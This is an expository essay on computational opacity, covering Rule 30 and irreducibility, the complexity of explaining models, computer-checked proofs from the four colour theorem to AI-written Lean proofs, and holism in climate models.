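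Averages over random starts are much easier to predict than the single run from one black cell. If each starting cell is black with probability 1/2, independently of the others, then every later cell is also black with probability 1/2, as *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states. Its proof relies on a lemma that is too strong, that XORing a fair random bit with any other bit gives a fair bit. This fails when a bit is XORed with itself, since the result is always 0. The theorem is still true, because Rule 30 turns a completely random row into another completely random row, so the left-hand cell stays independent of the other two. None of this applies to the run from one black cell, as the paper notes.

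### What computational irreducibility means

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome faster than by running it. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld define an irreducible cellular automaton as one whose state after *t* steps can be found only by running it for *t* steps or doing an equivalent amount of computing. They admit that this definition is loose, because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different machines. Wolfram also allowed that an irreducible system might have some "superficial reducibility", which makes the boundary between reducible and irreducible systems even vaguer.

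The third prize question is more precise. Even a proof that work proportional to *n* is necessary would leave room for a method much faster than running Rule 30 directly, which takes about *n*² cell updates, as *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) points out. For the billionth cell, that is about 10<sup>18</sup> updates, while a method that took *n* steps would need only 10<sup>9</sup>.

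Mathematicians have proved that some computations have no large shortcut. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed that giving a computer enough extra time always lets it solve problems it could not solve before, a result now called the time hierarchy theorem. Some problems therefore need most of the time that the obvious method takes. The theorem proves that such problems exist, but not that predicting a particular automaton is one of them.

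An automaton is universal if it can carry out any computation when given a suitable starting row. Rule 110, another of the 256 elementary rules, has been proved universal. Therefore, no algorithm can correctly answer certain questions about its long-term behaviour for every starting row, such as whether a pattern will eventually die out. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable. Some starting rows are still easy to predict. For example, an entirely white row stays white under Rule 110.

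The claim that irreducibility is common is a conjecture. Wolfram sorted automata by eye into four classes and suggested, based on numerical experiments, that most automata in the two complex classes are irreducible. Appearances are an unreliable guide, since Rule 90 looks just as random as Rule 30 when it starts from a random row, and Wolfram put both in the same class. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of only one elementary rule proved to be irreducible, Rule 110, when they wrote *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. No one has proved that Rule 30 is universal or that it is irreducible.

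Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper treats "irreducible" and "undecidable" as interchangeable, for lack of a better choice. This is risky because undecidability concerns questions with no time limit, whereas irreducibility concerns how much computation it takes to reach an answer that is certain to come. Anyone can find the billionth centre cell of Rule 30 by running the rule for long enough. The payment engine always stops within 500 steps, so every question about what it will do is decidable. It is hard to predict because of the number of starting cases.

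### Coarser descriptions

People who use a simulation rarely need every detail of its final state. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether an automaton that is unpredictable cell by cell might be predictable in a coarser description.

Their method groups the cells into blocks of *N* and replaces each block with a single symbol from a smaller set. This coarsening discards information. They then look for a new automaton that works on these symbols. For every starting row, running the original automaton for *N* steps and then coarsening the result must give exactly the same row as coarsening the starting row and then running the new automaton for one step.

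One of their examples, Rule 146, produces complicated, random-looking patterns. If one divides its cells into groups of three and calls a group black only when all three cells are black, the groups follow Rule 128. Under Rule 128, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black before, so every black region shrinks steadily from its edges. One can therefore predict how long a black region will last, even though the fine detail around it looks random.

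Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, but this did not make 240 unpredictable rules predictable. Many of the 256 were simple to begin with, and some complex rules only turned into other complex rules. For instance, one coarse version of Rule 110 merely reduces 64 possible blocks to 63 symbols.

A coarse description can also be predictable because it has almost no content. Rule 110 never produces the block 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. If a coarse description shows only whether each block of five cells is 01010, the answer is always no after the first coarse step. Israeli and Goldenfeld give this as an example of an irreducible rule with a predictable coarse description, but concede that it is trivial. Their better example, Rule 146, has not been proved irreducible.

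Rule 30 is among the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain. They did not know whether limited computing power or something deeper caused the failure. In their longer paper, they argue that the probability of finding some coarse description approaches 1 as the blocks get larger, but that description is not guaranteed to answer a question anyone cares about.

The questions that matter depend on the process. A climate scientist may be satisfied with an average temperature, and a finance director may want to know roughly how many invoices the payment engine will hold each month. But checking that the engine never pays an impostor requires knowing what it does under a single rare combination of facts, and a description that averages over cases would lose that information.

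### Counting paths through software

Symons and Horner counted the paths through ordinary software and found that even short programs have too many to test. A correct result on one path does not guarantee a correct result on another, so someone relying on tests alone would have to test every path to be sure that a program was correct.

Testing a random sample gives a weaker kind of knowledge. Suppose an auditor picks 20,000 of the payment engine's 2<sup>40</sup> starting cases at random and all of them pass. The auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.015% of the cases fail. That still allows up to about 165 million failing cases, any one of which would be enough for an impostor.

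The argument depends on the tester knowing nothing else about the program. The number of steps or paths measures the work required by the most obvious method, and a better method may exist. Computing row 1,048,576 of Rule 90 step by step takes about as many cell updates as the payment engine has cases, but Lucas's test gives the row almost immediately.

Engineers usually make a program easier to check by dividing it into modules. Suppose a program has ten modules, each with four two-way branches and therefore 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 paths. If the modules do not affect each other, an engineer can test them separately with 10 × 16 = 160 checks. If every branch can affect what happens in every other module, the engineer has to test all 16<sup>10</sup> = 2<sup>40</sup> combinations, or about 1.1 trillion.

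Modules are rarely completely independent, because modules that never affected each other would hardly form one program. But a little communication between them adds little testing. Suppose the modules run in sequence and each passes a single yes/no value to the next. The first module still has 16 paths. Each of the other nine needs testing with both possible incoming values, which makes 32 checks per module and 304 in all. If each module passed on four yes/no values, the total would be 16 + 9 × 256 = 2,320. The engineer can then trace the possible values from one module to the next to find out what the whole program can do.

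These savings disappear if a module can make undeclared changes to something the others use, such as a shared variable. How far real simulation code avoids this is an empirical question.

Each module also needs a clear statement of what it guarantees. In the payment engine, one group of rules determines whether the account is safe, and rule 311 uses the result. Rule 402, which accepts any government body, looks reasonable until someone defines "safe". If the company defines a safe account as one whose bank details are either unchanged for 30 days or confirmed, an auditor can see from rule 402 alone that it violates the definition. Once every rule that can conclude "account is safe" meets the definition, and every rule that can release a payment requires that conclusion, the company has its assurance for all 2<sup>40</sup> cases, and the auditor has had to inspect at most 500 rules.

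### Questions about one decision and about all decisions

Computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, can sometimes show that no clever method is likely to exist. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Pablo Barceló, Mikaël Monet and colleagues applied it to requests for explanations. They compared three kinds of model that turn yes/no inputs into a yes/no decision:

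- a decision tree, which asks one question at a time and branches on the answer
- a linear model, which gives each answer a number of points and says yes if the total reaches a threshold
- a neural network with several layers

One of their requests concerns sufficient reasons. A set of answers is a sufficient reason for a decision if it guarantees that decision whatever the other answers are. In the payment example, the answers that satisfied rules 12 and 87 are a sufficient reason for releasing the money.

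This is a local question because it is about one decision. The global question is whether a set of questions is enough to settle the decision in every case. Shahaf Bassan, Guy Amir and Guy Katz added this version in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024).

In the table, "easy" means that the number of computing steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no method can achieve this for every model of that kind unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that computers can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

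| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these answers enough to fix this decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of answers that fixes this decision? | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Are these questions enough in every case? | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of questions that is enough in every case? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

For linear models, global questions are harder to answer than local ones. To check whether certain answers guarantee a "yes", a person keeps them fixed, gives every other question its least favourable answer, and adds up the points. It is harder to find out whether a question can ever change the decision. Suppose four questions are worth 4, 6, 10 and 14 points, a fifth is worth 1 point, and the threshold is 12. The fifth question changes the decision only when the others total exactly 11, which never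 happens because their points are all even. With forty arbitrary numbers there may be no such shortcut, and the task becomes the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total, which is known to be hard.

For decision trees, the smallest sufficient set of inputs is easier to find for all decisions together than for a single decision. A single decision may have many sufficient reasons, and finding the smallest can mean searching through a great number of combinations. For all decisions together, there is only one smallest set, which contains every question that ever makes a difference. To test a question, a computer compares every branch possible after a yes with every branch possible after a no. The question matters if two of these branches lead to different decisions but don't conflict on any other question. A tree with 1,000 branches needs at most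 a million comparisons.

The problems in all four rows are hard for neural networks. But Bassan, Amir and Katz proved that for these networks, too, finding the smallest set is easier in its global form, which is in a lower complexity class but still intractable.

Which model is easiest to explain also depends on the question asked. Barceló and colleagues considered another local question, which is how many ways of filling in the remaining answers lead to a "yes" when some answers are fixed. Counting them is easy for decision trees but hard for linear models, unless the linear model's points are small whole numbers.

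The payment engine is not in the table, but in the worst case it behaves like a neural network. If every rule in an engine has the form "if these answers, then release", asking whether it always releases the payment is the same as asking whether a list of alternatives covers all possibilities, a standard hard problem in logic. Checking whether some answers are enough to fix one decision is the same problem with those answers filled in. A decision tree avoids this because each case follows exactly one branch, whereas rules can overlap. Someone could rewrite the rules as a tree, but the tree might be enormous. So even if anyone can read an engine's rules, there may be no fast general method for answering a local question about it.

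Combining simple models can have the same effect. Bassan, Amir and colleagues found in *What Makes an Ensemble (Un)Interpretable?* (2025) that an ensemble of a small, fixed number of models remains tractable if they are decision trees, but not if they are linear models. For example, suppose three linear models decide by majority. One always outputs no, another outputs yes when the total is at least 100, and the third outputs yes when the total is at most 100. The majority is yes only when the total is exactly 100, and finding out whether that can happen is the subset-sum problem again.

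All these hardness results describe the worst case as models grow. A computer can still try all 2<sup>40</sup> cases of the payment engine in thirteen days, and a particular large engine may have a structure that makes the problem easy.

They also depend on P and NP being different, which nobody had proved by late November 2026. Other assumptions about hardness have recently failed. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to determine whether a logical formula can be true must grow exponentially with the number of its variables. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that this lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that he raised it to 96% after a related conjecture was proved.

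The refutation has had no practical effect on problems like those in the table. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store.

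## Computer proofs in which every step is checked

Mathematicians and philosophers were arguing about opaque computations long before Humphreys wrote about simulations. The dispute began in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem with the help of a computer. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour. The rules of the computation were explicit, but it had far too many steps for a person to check.

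### The four colour theorem

Appel and Haken argued by contradiction, supposing that some maps need five colours and taking the smallest such map. They needed to consider only maps in which three countries meet at every junction. The average country in such a map has 6 − 12/*F* sides, where *F* is the number of countries including the surrounding sea, so at least one country has five sides or fewer. If that country has three sides, erasing one of its borders merges it with a neighbour and gives a smaller map, which can be coloured with four colours. When the border is put back, the country has only three neighbours, so one of the four colours is free for it.

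In 1879 Alfred Kempe showed how to free a colour when the country has four sides, by swapping two colours along a chain of countries. He thought further swaps would always deal with five sides, but one swap can disrupt another. Gonthier writes in *Formal Proof* that it took ten years for anyone to spot the mistake and almost a century to correct it.

Appel and Haken corrected it by looking at larger groups of countries, which mathematicians call configurations. They listed configurations and showed that the smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that each one is reducible, which means that the smallest five-colour map cannot contain it. Together these results show that no five-colour map exists.

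The number of configurations depends on the version of the proof. *When is a computer proof a proof?* (Paulson, 2023) gives 1,936 for the 1976 proof, while *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey) gives 1,834 for the version published in 1977. The list later shrank to 1,482, according to *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (Lamberov, 2024). A simpler proof that Neil Robertson and three colleagues published in 1997 needs 633.

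The original computation took more than 1,200 hours on three machines. People also had to examine about ten thousand cases by hand, and Paulson notes that Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this work and that nobody seemed to worry about her mistakes. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, repeat Appel's recollection that, at an early talk, listeners over 40 doubted the computer, while those under 40 doubted the 700 pages of hand calculations.

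### Tymoczko's argument and its critics

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer proof of the four colour theorem had changed mathematics. Traditionally, he said, a proof convinces people, and they can survey it and write it in a formal language. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this proof, so mathematicians had to rely on the machine. Their confidence in it rests on facts about hardware and programming learned from experience. Tymoczko concluded that the four colour theorem was the first theorem known empirically, much as a physicist knows the result of an experiment.

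He compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician whose authority is so great that other Martians accept whatever he says without proof. Lamberov points out that people build computers and can explain how they work, and that a computer's proof has the same structure as any other proof, whereas Simon offers no proof at all.

Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko sometimes uses "survey" to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it step by step. Tymoczko's argument only works with the second meaning, because many long proofs that people wrote and checked by hand also can't be taken in at a glance, and nobody thinks of them as experiments.

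Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the act of verifying it. He argued that a good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense when a student cannot follow it, and so is a computer's proof that no mathematician can follow. Teller seems right about what a proof is, but Tymoczko was also asking how anyone knows that the theorem is true, and a proof that nobody has verified does not explain that by itself.

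A mathematician in the middle of a long proof often relies on her memory of having proved an earlier step. She does not first test whether her memory is reliable, and her paper does not list it among its premises. Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that she may trust her memory unless she has a reason to doubt it, and that her knowledge still comes from reasoning. He said the same of Appel and Haken's computer, which went through the cases as they would have, only faster. Reading a thermometer is different, because it is not a way of carrying out one's own reasoning. Duede and Davey defend Burge's view.

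Duede and Davey say the computer checked that each configuration could be coloured with four colours, but the proof needs the stronger property of reducibility. Their mistake does not affect Burge's argument, because the test for reducibility is just as mechanical.

Tymoczko and Burge disagree about how to classify the knowledge, but either could accept that the program might contain a mistake. The classification also does not settle how confident to be in the result. Dag Prawitz agrees with Tymoczko that the theorem is known empirically, yet he thinks a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. For anyone relying on the result, a more pressing worry than classification is that the program may not do what its programmers intended. Gonthier notes that running it several times would not reveal such a mistake, because it would give the same wrong answer every time.

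### How a proof checker works

One solution is to have the computer record its steps in a form that a second, much simpler program can check. The payment engine's trace already has this form. For each row, a checker a few dozen lines long would confirm that the rule is one of the company's 500, that its conditions appear among the clerk's answers or in earlier rows, and that the new conclusion is the one the rule gives. The check does not depend on how the engine chose its rules, so the same trace would get the same result even if the engine were faulty or someone had guessed the whole trace.

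A "hold" also has a checkable proof. The engine can supply the complete set of facts it ended with. The checker then confirms that the set contains the clerk's answers, that no rule adds anything to it, and that "release" is not in it.

Proof checkers for mathematics check each step of a proof against the rules of logic. In Coq and Lean, two widely used systems, a proof is a piece of data that has a type, just as 3 has the type "whole number". A proof of "*A* implies *B*" is a function *f* that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*. If *x* is a proof of *A*, then *f x* is a proof of *B*. To check this inference, the program only has to confirm that *x* has the type *f* accepts.

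The system's kernel does this checking. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. A reader who trusts the kernel has to examine only the statement proved and the axioms assumed, regardless of who or what found the proof. This is attractive even for ordinary mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026).

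### Gonthier's formal four colour proof

In 2000, Georges Gonthier began trying to prove that part of the 1997 program was correct. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had defined correctness properly. To resolve this, he formalised the entire theorem in Coq, including the parts that people had checked by hand, and finished in 2005.

Of the 633 configurations, the 137 hardest each involve about 20 million cases. Checking these 2.7 billion cases at one per second, without sleep, would take a person 87 years. Gonthier wrote a procedure that tests any configuration, rather than writing out the cases, and proved a lemma that whenever the procedure returns "true", the configuration is reducible. Coq's kernel checked the proof of the lemma inference by inference. For each configuration, it then only had to run the procedure and get "true".

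The lemma applies to every input, so it gives knowledge of all runs. It also removes the worry about programmer error, at least for this procedure, because the lemma would be false if a bug let through an irreducible configuration. Nobody has to read a trace of the 20 million cases, and the finished proof does not contain one.

A sceptical reader still has to check that the final theorem means what it appears to mean. Gonthier's first version of the theorem was about abstract combinatorial objects whose definitions took 5,000 lines. He therefore proved a second version, about regions of the ordinary plane, that relies on only about 40 lines of topology and 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers.

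Those few lines matter because the theorem could be false with different definitions of a neighbour or a region. If a pie is cut into five slices, all five touch at the centre, so the map would need five colours if touching at a single point made two regions neighbours. Gonthier's definition of a neighbour excludes such corners. The theorem would also be false if one country could consist of several separate pieces, so he requires each region to be connected.

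### Proofs by very large searches

The four colour computation is small by current standards. The proof that Paulson cites as the largest concerns triples of whole numbers that satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. It shows that one can colour each whole number up to 7,824 red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof takes up 200 terabytes. A person reading one character per second would need more than six million years to finish it.

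To show that a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, a computer can print one, and anyone can test the triples in it. Showing that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825 means ruling out more than 10<sup>2355</sup> possibilities. A program called a SAT solver does this by choosing colours for some numbers and working out which colours those choices force on others. If 3 and 4 are red, for instance, then 5 must be blue, and if 12 is also blue, then 13 must be red. When such a chain ends in a contradiction, the solver discards every colouring that contains the choices that led to it. It records these deductions so that a separate program can check them.

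A huge computer search showed in 1989 that there is no projective plane of order 10. Such a plane would be an arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line, in which any two lines meet at exactly one point. Paulson considers this result important for combinatorics, even though nobody can survey the proof. He thinks mathematicians have to accept this kind of help from machines, but he denies that it makes their subject empirical. When he wrote in 2023, extensive calculations already suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but no mathematician accepted them as a proof.

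### Local, global and intermediate surveyability

In 2006, O. Bradley Bassler distinguished two ways in which a proof can be surveyable. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can follow every step from one line to the next, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp its structure and see why its steps are enough to establish the theorem. Bassler's "local" is more demanding than Imbert's "locally transparent" because it requires that a person be able to survey the whole proof, step by step.

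Lamberov considers the four colour proof globally but not locally surveyable. Its strategy fits into a few paragraphs and the relations between its parts are clear, but nobody can follow all the steps. The same could be true of the 200-terabyte proof, because anyone can understand the plan of following each choice of colours until it fails. But the plan doesn't explain why 7,825 is the first number at which every colouring fails. Someone can therefore survey a proof globally without understanding why the theorem is true.

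Lamberov adds an intermediate kind, "mesoscopic" surveyability, in which a person understands elementary steps in groups. He thinks spatial intuition makes this possible. Experts in knot theory, for example, can picture a loop of string moving between positions and know that a long series of formal steps corresponds to the movement. Homotopy type theory, a formal language in which proofs behave somewhat like paths through a space, might let people read computer-checked proofs in the same way. Lamberov also sees progress in Gonthier's proof, which turned some of the earlier program's search into explicit pieces of proof.

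The idea resembles dividing a program into modules, and people plausibly follow long proofs this way. But Lamberov offers no evidence that readers of formal proofs gain such intuition, and he says the question probably needs empirical study.

### The AI-written proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts produced by an internal model, which it introduced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They presented solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

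About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project's blog about formal mathematics. The three withdrawn papers had none. This is only weak evidence in favour of checking, because a single error caused all three withdrawals and more than half of the papers had no code. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a note in which OpenAI had already warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

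The Xena post proposes four questions for anyone who wants to rely on AI-written Lean code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, which applies them to the 26 Lean files behind its own website, gives the full list:

1. Does the formal statement match what the paper claims?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

In the website's audit of itself, six kernels accepted all 26 files, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Thirteen statements on the website's pages were stronger than what the files proved. One audit is a small sample, but its mistakes were much more often in the descriptions than in the proofs.

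The Xena post describes the same kind of gap in OpenAI's release. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a lesser result, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture.

Even a two-line statement can be wrong. The Xena post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is harmless because the kernel would reject any attempted proof. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous.

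Some formal statements are too long to check at a glance. In 2026 the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal version says, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exceptional groups. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is the right one is that Axiom managed to prove it. This is partly reasonable, because if a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a definition that was too broad could let in extra groups without making the theorem false, so someone still needs to read the definitions carefully.

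Compiling the code can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked the author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines, and the check needed a machine with 96 processor cores. Reading the code nonstop at one line per second would take 150 days. The third question is needed because a file that included the theorem as an axiom would compile without proving it.

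In July 2026, users found a flaw that let Lean's kernel accept an invalid proof, and Lean's developers quickly fixed it (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean now includes several kernels, so if one makes a mistake, at least one other will probably catch it. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Anthropic's model Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under heavy human supervision.

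The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so there is still some circularity. But a false theorem could now get through only if the official kernel wrongly accepted the proof about con-leche and con-leche also has a flaw that affects the theorem, or if something went wrong in the software that runs them.

A result is proved if its formal statement is right and its proof passes these tests, whoever wrote the proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians turned to con-leche to check it. In December OpenAI posted six papers about the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is false if any space matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026)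 notes that Lean accepted the proof for one such space, while the papers say that there are infinitely many. One is enough to refute the conjecture, but the claim that there are infinitely many needs a separate check.

### Valid, meaningful and understood

Duede and Davey ask whether people can know a theorem when an opaque model wrote the proof and nobody can read it. They imagine a neural network that has never made a mistake in deciding whether a map needs more than four colours. If it approved every case in the four colour proof, mathematicians would have strong evidence for the theorem, but that evidence would rest only on the network's track record. Nobody could say what reasoning the network had carried out.

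Duede and Davey conclude that if the model stores a formal proof and a transparent checker accepts it, people have real mathematical knowledge, however opaque the model is. The checker does what a person would do, so by Burge's argument its work counts as an extension of human reasoning. Duede and Davey require that people understand both the checker's algorithm and how its code carries it out, which are two of Creel's forms of transparency.

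Real kernels may not fully meet this condition, since their programmers have optimised them for speed, and con-leche's users mostly rely on a proof about its code instead of reading the code. Still, a kernel is much easier to understand than the model that wrote the proof. The argument seems sound as long as its conclusion is only that the formal statement follows from the axioms.

A proof can be valid even though the statement it proves fails to express what people meant. Suppose the payment company asks for a proof that its engine never pays an unsafe account, and a programmer defines "safe" as "the engine has concluded that the account is safe". If every rule that releases a payment requires that conclusion, the theorem is true in all 2<sup>40</sup> cases and any kernel will accept a short proof of it. But rule 402 will still let the company pay someone posing as a government body. Proofs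 about the behaviour of AI systems can fail in the same way.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that no program can reliably remove this gap. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no computer can do. The result concerns all possible texts, so people can still agree on what a particular theorem means, as they can with Gonthier's 40 lines of topology.

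In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) argue that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable. They call a proof correct if someone could translate it into a formal system. Correctness is not sufficient because a machine could produce endless correct proofs of statements that nobody cares about. They add that much of the value of proving things comes from the definitions and methods that people develop on the way. Nor is correctness necessary, since mathematicians can learn a great deal from a failed proof. For example, Gonthier presents the correct proof of the four colour theorem as a refinement of Kempe's failed one.

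This is compatible with Duede and Davey's conclusion, because knowing that a theorem is true is only one of the things people want from a proof. That knowledge may be enough for the payment company, but a mathematician usually wants more. The worry about pointless theorems hardly applies to OpenAI's release, which dealt with problems that mathematicians had already posed. People will have to study the papers to find out whether they contain methods that others can use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

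Formalising a proof can produce understanding. Gonthier found that making every step explicit forced him to see why the four colour proof works, and while doing so he discovered a new combinatorial definition of what makes a map flat. When a model does the formalising, no person has to work through the steps this way. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but fear that a hasty one would do lasting damage.

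The accompanying paper may not explain the proof that Lean checked. OpenAI's model also produced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the two arguments do not correspond. Someone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true may therefore be studying an argument that Lean has never checked.

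## Case studies of scientific simulations

Climate models are the best-studied example of simulations that their own makers struggle to understand. General circulation models, the largest kind, have several million lines of code (Jebeile and Crucifix 2020, *Multi model ensembles in climate science*). The scientists who build these models can read any line of the code, but they often want to know which part of the model caused a wrong result.

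### Why a climate model might stand or fall as a whole

Some parts of a general circulation model apply the laws of physics directly to moving air and water. Other parts, called parameterisations, approximate processes that are too small for the model's grid or require too much computation to simulate directly, such as cloud formation.

In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue that modellers cannot tell how much each part of a climate model contributes to its successes and failures. In *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, O'Loughlin (2023) traces their argument to three features of how people build these models.

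The first is "fuzzy modularity". The modules exchange values throughout a run, so the result comes from their interaction and not from adding up separate results. For instance, clouds change how much sunlight reaches the ocean, and the ocean changes how much moisture is available to form clouds. Modellers also develop each new module inside the existing model, so they fit it to the modules already there.

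The second is the kludge, programmers' slang for code that works but is clumsy and poorly understood. A kludge improves the version of the model it was written for, by the measures used at the time, but nobody knows how well it will suit a later version.

Over the years, later parts of a model come to depend on earlier ones, including the kludges. Modellers tend to leave early choices alone, because changing one would disrupt everything that depends on it. Lenhard and Winsberg call this third feature "generative entrenchment", a term they take from the philosopher William Wimsatt.

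They conclude that when such a model disagrees with observations, scientists can judge only the model as a whole. This is the Duhem problem within a single program. They write in their abstract that tracing results to parts is "either extremely difficult or even impossible". Much of the later debate is about the stronger claim, that it is impossible.

### How tuning hides errors

Tuning a model means adjusting its parameters until its output matches observations. Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, argues that tuning erodes the separation between modules. His simplified example is a parameter for how much moisture the air takes up. Modellers choose a value that makes the model reproduce known data, such as the average cloud cover over the tropics, rather than deriving it from the behaviour of molecules. They leave the other parameters as they are, so any errors in the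 rest of the model affect the choice.

Suppose, for illustration, that the Earth reflects 100 watts of sunlight per square metre, 50 from clouds and 50 from everything else. A mistake in a model's ice module raises the second figure to 53. The modellers see a total of 103 and adjust a cloud parameter until the clouds reflect 47. The total is now correct, but the model has an error in its clouds as well as the original one in its ice.

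Years later, someone corrects the ice module. The total reflected sunlight falls to 97, so the model absorbs too much sunlight and its climate becomes too warm. The correction has made the model's results worse, and the ice module appears to be at fault because it was changed last, so the team may well restore the old error.

Real models offer many more opportunities for this. Lenhard reports that a typical cloud scheme has more than two dozen parameters, most with no clear physical meaning. If 24 parameters had only two possible values each, they would have 2<sup>24</sup> (about 16.8 million) combinations, and testing each one would require running the whole model.

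When scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research gave their climate model new data on emissions of greenhouse gases and aerosols, which are fine particles in the air, its surface temperatures came out too high. O'Loughlin reports that they ran the model nearly 300 times in different configurations before they identified the cloud components as the main cause. This made physical sense, because clouds form around aerosols. Although the scientists were diagnosing a fault rather than tuning the model, they could still judge a change only by its effect on the whole model. Since 300 runs can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, modellers need physical reasoning to decide which ones to try.

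### Bad engineering or hidden detail

Newman thinks Lenhard and Winsberg mistake poor engineering for a limit on what people can know. In his view, a large program is opaque only if its developers failed to divide it into manageable components. He agrees that checking every possible path through a program is impossible, but thinks a well-structured program makes it unnecessary. Kludges create what engineers call technical debt. They save time at first but lead to errors and extra maintenance for as long as people use the program.

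Newman's main evidence in *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity* (2015) is a 2011 study by Li and colleagues of a large commercial system that went through six releases in 17 years. Defects that involved several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as those confined to one, and were six to eight times more likely to survive into the next release. Newman adds that 80% of these defects were in 20% of the components.

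The concentration of the worst faults in a few components is encouraging, since redesigning those components might prevent many of these faults. But Lenhard and Winsberg could also cite this study in support of their view. If the modules of a climate model interact constantly, many of its faults probably involve several modules, and the engineers found such faults very hard to remove.

Newman has some sympathy for fuzzy modularity because blurred boundaries between modules may make a model more realistic, although he thinks they also make it harder to test. He seems to concede more than he intends. Good engineering can remove the kludges and prevent undeclared changes between modules, but a realistic model must still let clouds affect the ocean, because they do so in the real climate.

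Durán and Formanek argue instead that good engineering produces opacity of its own. They cite Timothy Colburn and Gary Shute's account of information hiding, in which designers deliberately hide the details of one level of a program from people working at a higher level. For example, a programmer who needs a square root calls a ready-made routine and gets a number without seeing the method. Durán and Formanek conclude that even in well-made software, people cannot relate the program to what the machine is physically doing.

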